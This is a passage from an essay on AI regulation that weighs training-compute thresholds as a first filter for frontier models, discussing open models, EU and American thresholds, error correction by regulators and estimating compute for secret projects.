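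Powerful open models strengthen the objection because a state or a company can build on a model that someone else trained. It would then need little compute of its own, and controls on large clusters would have less effect. Ansari concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier.

But Ansari also accepts compute thresholds as a first check, as do Bommasani and colleagues. The defence of this use is essentially Heim and Koessler's argument that a filter only has to be easy to apply and roughly right.

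Some commenters on the Californian academics' draft thought compute thresholds useful and necessary, and others wanted the draft to reject them more firmly, but all who discussed them acknowledged serious flaws. The sceptics are right that the errors will grow as methods change. A threshold can still be useful as a first filter if regulators can correct its mistakes, by designating a smaller model, as the EU can, or by dropping a harmless one after testing. The growing errors are a much better argument against using the compute total to decide whether a company may release a model.

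A compute threshold is easy to apply as a filter only if the developer is willing to report its total training compute. SK Telecom's disclosures about A.X K1 showed that a rough filter can work for a state-funded project that is open about its methods. For a secret project, another government would have to estimate chips, running time and efficiency from intelligence. Its estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, which is the gap between the European and American thresholds. Whatever the estimate, that government would still have no way to require the tests that are supposed to follow.
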